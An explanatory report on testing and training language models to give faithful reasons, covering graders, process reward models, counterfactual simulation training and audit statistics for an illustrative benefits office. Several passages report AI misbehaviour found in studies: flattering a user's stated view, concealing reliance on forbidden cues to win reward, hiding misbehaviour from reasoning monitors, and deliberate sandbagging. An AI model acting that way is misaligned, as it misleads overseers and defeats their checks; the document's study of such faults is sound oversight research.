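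Models also have trouble recognising flawed reasoning they have written themselves. In Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ten models wrote answers with deliberately flawed rationales and then judged them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between their judgements and what they had been told to write was 0.79 when the answer was wrong but 0.58 when it was right. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the models failed to write a flawed rationale.

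### Models trained to score each step

Process supervision means giving feedback on each step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school mathematics problems in 2022. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements of individual steps in solutions written by a model. Developers use such data to train process reward models, which estimate

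P(step t is correct | the problem and steps 1 to t)

According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the training data usually mark where the first error occurs. Later steps are harder to label. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number.

Process reward models are trained to check steps, but the most accurate of the three that Sun and colleagues tested did worse on VAIR solutions than on other solutions. It rejected a solution if any step scored below 0.5. It correctly judged 67.8 percent of the VAIR solutions, compared with 93.8 percent of the solutions with wrong answers and 79.3 percent of the sound ones. It caught 91 percent of the circular solutions but only 49 percent of those with a missing step.

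A missing step can't be scored, and each remaining step may look fine on its own. The model can detect the gap only by checking whether the step after it follows from the earlier ones.

Training labels may also contribute to the problem. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model continue a solution several times from each step. They then label the step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Suppose a solution starts by multiplying 80 by 0.2 to find 15 percent of it. If the model corrects this mistake and reaches the right answer, 12, in eight of ten continuations, the false step gets a label of 0.8. Labels become more misleading as models get better at recovering from mistakes.

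Sun and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture. It fits an earlier result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained a process reward model on PRM800K's human labels and found that it outperformed the existing open ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that even wrong solutions often contain many correct steps before the first error. Steps labeled correct can therefore outnumber those labeled incorrect in the training data, which makes models more likely to accept wrong steps.

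### Flaws that a grader might forgive

A reasonable teacher might give full marks to a solution that skips an obvious step. In one VAIR problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 described the omission as minor and gave the solution full marks.

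People were also close to chance on skipped steps. The grading instructions mentioned "logical leaps", but no solution in the six worked examples lost marks for skipping a step. Experts also treat skipped steps differently. The *ProcessBench* guidelines counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, while Yeadon and colleagues counted an omission only if it led to a false statement. The choice of standard affects a grader's measured accuracy. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), most models' accuracy changed when proofs that scored 6 out of 7 were counted as correct along with perfect ones.

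The objection explains some of the failures but not all. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. Even if these included all 228 solutions with a skipped step, GPT-5 still missed about 256 of the other 773, or about a third. Claude Fable 5 missed about 166, so skipped steps could account for all of its failures.

One of the worked examples was a shuffled solution, with an explanation of why it deserved only 1 out of 3. A grader that gives such a solution full marks is not applying the standard it was given. That should concern even an overseer who might forgive shuffled steps because all the calculations are there.

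Failing to catch a missing premise is much harder to excuse. A solution that uses a number the question never gave is like a loan assessment based on a made-up income. Three of the open models caught only 63 to 73 percent of these errors. Answer confirmation bias is also a less plausible explanation here, because a grader cannot solve the incomplete problem itself and compare answers.

### Setting up and measuring a grader

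An overseer should first have the reasoning graded without a reference answer. A correct reference answer seems to help little in finding flaws behind correct answers. In the physics study, providing one changed the detection rate for such flaws by −8 points (margin of error −20 to +3). In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct answer while the models checked steps, and found no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. The physics experiment also showed that an incorrect reference answer can do serious harm. Such errors are not rare. Yeadon and colleagues judged that 16 of the 99 benchmark questions they reviewed closely had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

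Hiding the solution's final answer is also sensible, but the evidence that it helps is weak. A strong grader can often work out the answer anyway. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed solutions one step at a time, graders did slightly worse than when they saw the whole solution, but that procedure also changed other things, such as the number of decisions each grader had to make.

The answer needs a separate check, because fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer look right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had language models judge factual answers, 23.2 percent of which were correct. A small model, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8 percent when it saw only the answers and 88.0 percent when it also saw the reasoning. By contrast, seeing the reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate from 43.0 to 18.8 percent.

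The grader should also name the first step that does not follow from the problem or from earlier steps. This wording covers skipped steps, many of which would pass if the grader were asked only for the first false step. Naming a step gives a person something specific to check, and the check is necessary because graders often name the wrong step. Without a reference answer, the physics graders flagged 62 percent of the faulty solutions on average but named the right step in only 26 percent. When the researchers gave them a false reference answer for sound solutions, the graders blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning in 83 percent of the resulting false alarms.

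The overseer can test a grader by including some solutions known to be flawed and some known to be sound. The flawed solutions need correct final answers, so that the grader can't catch them from the answer alone. In the physics study, flagging every wrong answer, without checking any reasoning, would have beaten every grader that worked without a reference answer. The sound solutions expose graders that flag nearly everything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97 percent of the faulty physics solutions, but also 92 percent of the sound ones.

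Let s be the share of planted flaws the grader catches, f the share of sound solutions it wrongly flags, and r the share of ordinary solutions it flags. The estimated share of ordinary solutions that are flawed is then

(r − f) / (s − f)

If the grader catches 75 percent of the planted flaws, wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound solutions and flags 23 percent of the ordinary solutions, the estimated share of ordinary solutions that are flawed is (0.23 − 0.10)/(0.75 − 0.10), or 20 percent.

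When serious flaws are rare, most flags will be false alarms. Suppose 13 of 1,000 correct answers rest on a failed argument, which is about the rate in the physics study. The same grader would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 99 other answers, so about one flag in eleven would be correct.

The estimate also depends on the grader catching real flaws as often as planted ones, and it may catch them less often. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that models' marks were closer to the reference marks on a synthetic set of proofs than on one written by people. The overseer should therefore add real mistakes to the test set as people find them.

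## Training language models to report and use their reasons

Suppose a lender finds that applicants' names change a language model's decisions, although its written reasoning never mentions them. The lender could ask the developer to train the model to report the name's influence or to stop using the name. Training can achieve either goal without the other. The model might learn to write "I refused this application partly because of the name", which is a faithful report, and continue to discriminate. If it learned to ignore names instead, it might still give false reasons for its decisions.

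### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, pursued the first goal. Their method turns simulatability into a training target by rewarding reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's answer to a changed input:

1. Take a question with two options and add a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The changed input is the same question without the cue.
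2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show a second language model, the simulator, the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts how the model answers without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if this prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning to state the cue's influence outright. Allow up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
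5. Train the model to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely, then return to step 2. The researchers ran up to six rounds.

Suppose the model answers B when the professor favours B, and A otherwise. If its reasoning contains only arguments for B, the simulator will probably predict B for the question without the professor's opinion and be wrong. If the model argues for A in its reasoning but then defers to the professor, the simulator can correctly predict A.

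The last step is contrastive, meaning that it learns from good and bad examples together. Write t⁺ for the faithful reasoning with its answer, t⁻ for the unfaithful version, and x for the question. Leaving out a tiny constant, the loss is

loss = −R log p(t⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(t⁻ | x))

The weight R rises to 5 when seeing the reasoning, rather than only the answer, changes whether a simulator's prediction is right.

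Plain accuracy would be a poor score here, because most answers don't change when someone adds a cue. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(true-positive rate × true-negative rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator correctly identifies as changed, and the true-negative rate is the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies as unaffected. Suppose a cue changes 20 of 100 answers. A simulator that always predicts "no change" is 80 percent accurate, but its G-mean is √(0 × 1) = 0. A model that attributed every answer to the cue would also score zero. A simulator that correctly identifies 16 of the 20 changed answers and 72 of the 80 unaffected ones has a G-mean of √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85.

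Training raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. Prompting helped much less. The best prompt, which described the test to the model, raised Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points, compared with about 36 from training. Training also helped with cues the models had not been trained on, raising Qwen3-235B's score on them from 35 to 70 percent. Accuracy on the questions usually fell by no more than one or two points.

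### Where the training did not help

Questions in real applications differ by more than a planted remark, so Hase and Potts also had a language model write related questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least". They kept only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed, so that the simulator would need the model's reasoning. Training on these pairs improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the answers improved as well, so the gain there did not come from the reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these questions either.

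Training also helped little with cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. It raised Qwen3-235B's score on these cues only from 53 to 57 percent, compared with 34 to 72 percent on cues that argue for an option. Hase and Potts call this a failure to generalise, but the model had trained on the same four cues used in the test. With two options, evidence against one is also evidence for the other. The model had apparently learned something narrower than how to report whatever influenced it.

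In another experiment, the researchers put the cue in the changed question instead of the original. The model then had to describe in its reasoning, in advance, how a cue would affect the answer, and it could only guess which cue to discuss. A loan application contains so many details that no readable explanation could describe how changing each one would have affected the decision. The lender would have to decide which influences the model must report.

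### A model that admits to flattery still flatters

One test question came from a woman who had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving. She asked whether this was unacceptable and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion, called the matter minor and answered "no". After training, the model first concluded in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would change its answer to match her view, and again answered "no".

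A reader can now tell that her opinion decided the answer, but the answer still flatters her. The training does not reward a model for ignoring a cue and can encourage it to follow one. The examples with the largest weight are mostly those where the cue changed the answer, and training on them makes both the admission and the changed answer more likely. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 partly because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models. Higher weights could increase that influence.

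A lender could still use such a model to find decisions that depended on a name and send them to a person for review. The lender should separately measure how often changing the name changes the decision, because a better G-mean doesn't show that this happens less often.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Training a model to use only accepted features is harder, and some methods attempt just one part of it, which is making the answer depend on what the model writes. Yu and colleagues, who found that rewarding only correct answers often lowered causal importance and sufficiency, also tried rewarding those properties directly:

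reward = correctness + α · sufficiency

or

reward = correctness + β · causal importance

Setting α and β to 1 worked best. Either addition generally raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with correctness alone. The method needs no expert examples, but it did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks that the model almost always failed at the start.

A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, which would let the verifier see the question. Yu and colleagues therefore built a stricter measure that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and used it only for evaluation. Scores on this measure also rose, so copying does not explain the whole gain. Causal importance needs a similar check for padding. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning that had grown longer tended to score higher on both measures. The extra length may reflect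 useful steps, but a developer should test whether the gain remains after removing any filler.

A little supervised training beforehand also helped. The researchers took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on these explanations without the final answers, then continued with ordinary rewards for correct answers. The approximate results at the end were:

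| Explanations used | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy was about 30 percent without the explanations and roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. Two explanations can hardly teach a model eight tasks, so the smallest sets probably improved accuracy by showing the model what useful reasoning looks like.

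*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes another way to make information about the answer pass through the written reasoning instead of directly from question to answer. But a loan refusal that depends entirely on the sentence "people from this postcode rarely repay" could do well on all these measures. To favour features the overseer accepts, the training has to include some information about which ones they are.

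### Learning from preferences that come with reasons

Developers often train a reward model on comparisons in which a person chooses the better of two outputs. Each choice provides at most one bit of information and doesn't show why the person made it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If people always compare a large red box with a small blue one, the reward model may learn to prefer red boxes rather than large ones.

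Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". It represents each of the robot's attempts as a vector φ and the task description as a vector θ, and computes the reward as φ · θ. A language model turns the reason into a third vector, ψ. ReCouPLe then splits the attempt into a part along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. If A is the preferred attempt and B the other, the two main terms of the loss are

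−log [exp r∥(A) / (exp r∥(A) + exp r∥(B))] + λ (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

The first term makes the preferred attempt score higher on the stated reason alone. The second pushes everything else to contribute equally to both attempts' scores. A third term, omitted here, keeps the stated reason from determining the whole reward.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1). The model represents picking up the large red box as (2, 3) and the small blue one as (1, 0), where the second entry happens to track colour. The rewards are 5 and 1, so the model correctly ranks the large box higher. With the colours swapped, the small red box would get 1 + 3 = 4 and the large blue one 2 + 0 = 2, so the model would wrongly rank the small box higher. The second term of the loss penalises this reliance on colour, since (3 − 0)² = 9. Once training has made the second entries equal, the larger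 box gets the higher reward whatever its colour.

This works much like the mask that Ross and colleagues used for classifiers, because both methods penalise a model for using anything outside the permitted part. But a reason specifies the only direction permitted for that comparison. Nobody has to mark pixels, and each comparison can have its own reason.

However, the model also learns what to store along the permitted direction. If the larger cube were red in every task, the loss could not stop the model from storing colour there. In the cube experiments, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, but the reason given was "the cube is larger" in all of them, so only size fitted every case. ReCouPLe therefore still depends on data in which the cue does not always accompany the accepted feature.

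The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model preferred the right attempt. In the versions with two training tasks, the percentages were:

| Training | Pick up | Place | Pick up, from images | Push, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 60.0 | 82.0 | 16.7 | 67.3 |
| Reasons as an extra score | 62.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 81.3 |
| ReCouPLe | 82.0 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 98.7 |

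All three methods used the same tasks, so the gain came from how ReCouPLe used the reasons. Adding reasons as an extra score helped much less, because the model could still use colour as well. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe scored 78.3 percent on the first task. But all the tests were simulations, and a program supplied the choices and the reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

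### Training judges to give the expected reasons

Some reward models are language models that write reasons before choosing the better response. Training them only on the choice can make the reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the reasons listed by human experts also appeared in a model's list. Training on choices alone lowered this share from 25.1 to 21.1 percent. Multiplying the reward for the right choice by a score for matching reasons raised it to 37.2 percent. On creative writing judged by different people, the share rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 percent. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model made choices that contradicted its reasons.

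In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only when both its choice and its reason matched a reference. Before training, 40.0 percent of a 14-billion-parameter model's correct choices on one benchmark rested on the wrong reason. That share was 46.9 percent after training on choices alone and 29.2 percent after training with the stricter reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons for training and judged the matches on the benchmark. Among its own correct choices, the share resting on the wrong reason was the lowest of any model, at 5.6 percent. The measure may therefore partly reflect how closely a model's reasons resemble Gemini's.

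Neither reward depends on whether the stated reasons produced the choice, so a model could learn to write the expected reasons and still choose by length or formatting. Some evidence suggests that the judgements themselves improved. Language models trained with Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7 percent across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 percent when the judge had learned from choices alone. A more direct test would be to change the length or formatting of a response and see whether the judge's choice changes.

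### Explanations written to please the reward model

A reward model that reads only a response's text can reward a language model for concealing how it reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave small language models maths problems with worked solutions and told them not to use the solutions. The reward model scored correct answers lower when the reasoning admitted using the solution than when it didn't mention the solution. In a second task, models chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker and a client, after being told not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

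On the pronoun task, choosing the highest-reward response out of 16 raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7 to 72.4 percent. To measure the profession's effect, the researchers replaced it with a neutral word such as "person". Choosing by reward widened the gap in stereotyped answers between the original and neutral versions from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but raised the share of explanations acknowledging the stereotype only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

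To fix this, they give the reward model the result of a counterfactual test. They run each prompt again without the solution or the profession. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response saying that the model used the forbidden cue before scoring it. The reward model can then penalise use of the cue even if the reasoning concealed it, so the model no longer gains reward by concealing it.

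They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer matched the cue, stopped matching it when they removed the cue, and came with no acknowledgement. With the larger of two reward models, the percentages of unfaithful explanations were:

| Training | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Admission added after any change of answer | 28.3 | 10.7 |
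| Admission added only if the answer stopped matching the cue | 23.6 | 12.3 |

The remedy clearly helped with pronouns but made little difference in maths. When Ferreira and colleagues took the majority answer from 16 samples, even the better version left 32.5 percent of the maths explanations unfaithful, compared with 27.2 percent before any training. They also had to know the forbidden cue in advance and remove it cleanly, which would be harder in a letter where several details hint at an applicant's religion.

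### When a check becomes a training target

All these methods train models on something an overseer might also want to use as evidence. Suppose that, before training, a faithful model passes a test 90 percent of the time and an unfaithful one 10 percent. A faithful model is then nine times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one. If developers train on the test until both kinds pass 90 percent of the time, a pass no longer helps tell them apart.

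A model trained against a monitor that reads its reasoning may continue to misbehave but stop showing it in the text, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They propose rewarding reasoning for being informative about the output in general, without feedback from any particular monitor. In their experiments, this recovered much of what earlier training had lost, as measured by separate tests. *Position* (2026) likewise argues for using measures of faithfulness as training objectives.

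Developers can therefore train on a check, but as with retrained classifiers, the overseer then needs a different kind of test, not just new examples of the same one. Hase and Potts' training looked broadly successful when they tested it on unfamiliar cues, and only the tests with related questions and with cues against an option showed how narrow the success was. If a developer has trained a loan model to report the influence of names, the lender could test other details of the application, cut the reasoning short, or look for the name's influence in the model's activations.

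The lender should also withhold some of these tests from the developer. A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on a held-out test has started to train on that test, even if they never use it to compute a reward.

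## Combining the tests into a verdict

An overseer who signs off a model vouches for a claim about it, so they need to know which claim the test results support. "It decides for the right reasons" could mean at least four things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not rely on one named cue, on the kind of input tested | Pairs of inputs that differ only in that cue | It relies on another cue |
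| It does not rely on any cue on a list | Such pairs for every cue on the list | It relies on a cue that nobody listed |
| It relies on the accepted features | Changes to accepted features alter the output as they should, and changes to everything else do not | It behaves differently on other kinds of input |
| It will have the same reasons on new inputs | Correct advance predictions about inputs from new places and periods | Later inputs differ in some further way |

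Suppose a city's housing-benefit office wants a language model to read each application form and letter, write a justification, and then approve or refuse the application. The office and its figures are illustrative.

### Before anyone edits an application

The office first lists income, savings, rent and household size as the accepted features. It also lists 20 details that must not matter, such as the applicant's name, their spelling, and whether the letter follows a template from a local advice centre. The centre mostly helps people who qualify, so its template predicts approval without being a reason for it.

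The office also sets the number of tests and the result that would stop the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends registering such choices before anyone knows the results, so that auditors can't adjust the standard to fit their findings.

The first test should be one that takes little work and uses existing records. An auditor trains a simple classifier on the 20 forbidden details alone and checks whether it can predict past decisions. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, ran a similar probe using only the articles' metadata. If the auditor's classifier succeeds, that would show that the records contain a usable cue, but not that the language model uses it.

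The auditor then looks at applications where a cue points to the wrong answer. Suppose the model wrongly approves 15 percent of ineligible applicants who used the template and 5 percent of those who did not. This gap is a good reason to test the template next, but the audit can't end there, because template letters may differ from other letters in several ways.

### What should stop the audit

The auditors now make 300 edited pairs for each of the 20 details, along with control edits. Editing 19 of the details changes no decisions. Rewording letters so that they no longer follow the template changes 24 of 300 decisions, but only three change when the letters are reworded just as extensively and still follow it. None of the 24 justifications mentions the template. The auditors stop here and return the model to its developer, since there is little point in checking the justifications of a model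 that is about to change.

Not every flag should have this effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 comparable models rely on a given cue, so the chance that a model relies on it is 20 percent before testing. A weak test flags 80 percent of the reliant models but also half of the sound ones. A strong test flags 95 percent of the reliant models and 5 percent of the sound ones.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
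|---|---|---|
| Reliant models flagged | 160 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Sound models flagged | 400 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Chance that a flagged model is reliant | 160/560 = 29% | 190/230 = 83% |

A flag justifies stopping if it comes from the strong test, but only another test if it comes from the weak one. A heatmap may be no better than the weak test, and edited pairs with a control may be nearly as good as the strong one. The office would have to measure both rates to find out.

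### Tests that fail together

The same calculation is easier to extend to several tests in the form of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25. One weak flag multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, giving 0.4, or 29 percent. If a second weak test also flags the model, and the two tests' errors are independent, the odds rise to 0.64, or 39 percent. But if both tests always flag the same models, the chance stays at 29 percent, because the second flag adds no information.

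Shared weaknesses matter even more when the results are clean. Suppose two graders read the model's justifications, and each misses 20 percent of reliant models. If their misses were independent, only 4 percent would get past both. But neither grader can find a cue that the justification leaves out, so nearly 20 percent could get past both. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests counting a second source of evidence as extra support when it rests on a sufficiently different mechanism. The screen of real applications and the edited pairs come closer to meeting that condition because they can fail for different reasons.

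Human auditors' misses can overlap strongly. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test in which 25 people examined records of experiments, some of which contained deliberate flaws. Individual auditors missed a given flaw 74 percent of the time, and between three and six people examined each record. If their misses had been independent, about a quarter of the flaws would have escaped everyone. Instead, 16 of the 33 did, so adding more auditors of the same kind helped much less than it would have with independent misses.

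### What no changed decisions can prove

The developer retrains the benefits model, and the auditors start again with new pairs, in case the old ones influenced the training. This time none of the edits changes a decision.

If an edit really changed a share p of decisions, the probability of observing no change in n independent pairs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound U is the share at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

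(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, U is 0.0099, or about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same answer. One changed decision would have raised the bound to about 1.6 percent.

A bound of 1 percent may be too loose for a large office. If 50,000 template letters arrive each year, the template could determine the outcome of up to 500 of them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 2,995 cases without an error.

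The bound applies only to the cue that the auditors edited and the kind of application they used. It also assumes that the pairs are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a rough correction for tests that come in clusters, which divides n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If the auditors made ten pairs from each of 30 letters, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 pairs are then worth about 158, and the bound rises to 1.9 percent.

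A claim about the whole list needs a further correction, because 20 separate bounds give 20 chances of being wrong. Dividing the 5 percent allowance equally among M cues gives a joint bound of about

ln(M / 0.05) / n

For 20 cues with 300 independent pairs each, this bound is 2 percent. Using 600 pairs per cue would bring it back to 1 percent. Lengthening the list to 200 cues, with 300 pairs each, would raise it only to 2.8 percent. But the list must have a known length. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, prove that no useful bound set by the sample size alone can cover an unlimited list. They also derive bounds that avoid this limit by using the data, but those assume that every sample could reveal any item. Edited pairs don't meet that assumption, because each pair reveals reliance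 only on what someone edited.

### From forbidden cues to accepted reasons

A model that refused everyone would have passed every test so far. The auditors therefore make 200 pairs in which the benefit rules require different decisions, for example by moving an applicant's savings across the legal limit. The model changes its decision correctly in 196 of them.

To look for unlisted cues, the auditors keep an application's income, savings, rent and household size, and replace everything else with material from another applicant. Five of 300 decisions change, which puts the upper bound on the rate of change at about 3.5 percent. A person reads those five for anything they have in common, and the auditors test any new suspected cue with its own edited pairs. This test can miss a cue that both applicants share, and it works only if the auditors can separate the accepted facts from the rest of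 the letter.

The justifications need their own tests. The model has to write each one before its decision, because text that comes afterwards can't have influenced it. The usual cue test isn't possible here because no forbidden edit changed a decision, so there are no cases in which to look for an admission. The auditors can instead use the 196 pairs to check whether the justification cites the fact that changed the decision. They should also cut justifications short to see whether the decisions depend on them, and have a grader check the steps. If savings decided a case but the justification cites the rent, the applicant may appeal on the wrong grounds. An office that found many such cases could perhaps still use the decisions, but it should not send out the justifications.

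To support the strongest claim, the auditors take applications from a district they have not used before and predict in writing how the model will respond to particular edits. At least half of the predictions should be that the decision will change, because "no change" is an easy guess. Lee and colleagues similarly think that explanations of a model's internals should make predictions that tests could prove wrong.

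Kaur points out that even a perfect test score places no limit on failures in real use unless something links the tested inputs to the real ones. If the model relied on the template in every Polish letter but in no English ones, auditors who tested only English letters would find no reliance, however many pairs they tested. The overseer has to state the assumption that new applications resemble the tested ones and check it as applications arrive.

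### Measuring the auditors

An audit team can estimate its own hit rate with planted faults, much as an overseer tests a grader. For the benefits model, the developer could train ten copies on records in which every template letter succeeds, and ten on records without that pattern. The auditors would receive all 20 copies without labels.

The developer must first confirm that the model learned to depend on the planted cue. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, planted five misleading sounds in training data, such as laughter with applause, but only four of the classifiers learned to depend on them. Their method clearly exposed three of the four and raised no false alarms on five clean classifiers. These results are encouraging, but the trial was very small. By the formula for zero failures, no false alarms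 on five classifiers rules out only a false-alarm rate above 45 percent.

Suppose the benefits auditors flag eight of the ten reliant copies and one of the ten sound ones. A clean verdict from them would then multiply the odds of reliance by 0.2/0.9, lowering the chance from 20 to about 5 percent. But ten reliant copies is a small sample, and the true rate at which the auditors flag such copies could plausibly be as low as 44 percent. A clean verdict would then lower the chance only to about 13 percent.

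How often auditors flag the sound copies matters too. With one cut-off for suspicion, the human auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues flagged 51 percent of the flawed records and 31 percent of the sound ones. With a lower cut-off, they flagged 82 and 73 percent. If a record starts with a 20 percent chance of being flawed, a flag would raise that chance to 29 percent with the higher cut-off and only 22 percent with the lower one, although the lower one may look better on hit rates alone. The strongest AI auditors in the study probably did better than the human ones.

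Some of the sound copies should also have harmless oddities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In the first phase, they classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three sound ones, partly because another team had given the models distracting habits. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that auditors can mistake a harmless oddity for the fault they are looking for.

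Hit rates also depend on the training used to plant the fault. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and had an AI agent look for them. Averaged over its tools, the agent succeeded in 51 percent of attempts on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22 percent on the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure a false-alarm rate.

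Real cues may be harder to find than planted ones. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), statistical tests flagged both versions of a planted cue but only 6 of 68 other criteria that should not have counted. A blind review of what each criterion measured identified the other 62. The hit rate for planted cues is therefore probably an upper limit on the hit rate for real ones.

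### What to sign, and when it expires

The office's report might state its main conclusion like this:

> The audit covers version 2 of the model, with its current instructions, on English-language applications from January to June. The auditors tested each of 20 listed details on 300 independent pairs, and changing the detail never changed the decision. They are 95 percent confident that none of these details changes more than 2 percent of such decisions. They did not test letters in other languages. In a blind trial, they flagged 8 of 10 models with a planted cue and 1 of 10 without one.

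The report should also include the list, the results for accepted features and justifications, the failed first round, and any tests the auditors planned but could not run. Readers can then see that the evidence supports a claim about the listed details, and how far it supports the stronger claims.

The conclusion should lapse when the conditions it names change. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends defining those changes in advance, and warns that a model's behaviour can change even if the model does not, for example when a company edits its instructions or adds a filter. The benefits office should test a full set of new pairs whenever the model is retrained, its instructions change, or it receives new kinds of data, such as a redesigned form or the first letters in another language. Software can run these tests quickly, so the office could also repeat them every month on recent applications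 and keep the slower human checks for major changes or an annual review.

If the office wants to use the same model for a new task, it must start again from the list of accepted features. In a search for organised fraud, for example, identical wording in many letters might be a legitimate reason for suspicion. The earlier audit, which found that the model did not use the template, would be no evidence that the model was fit for that task.
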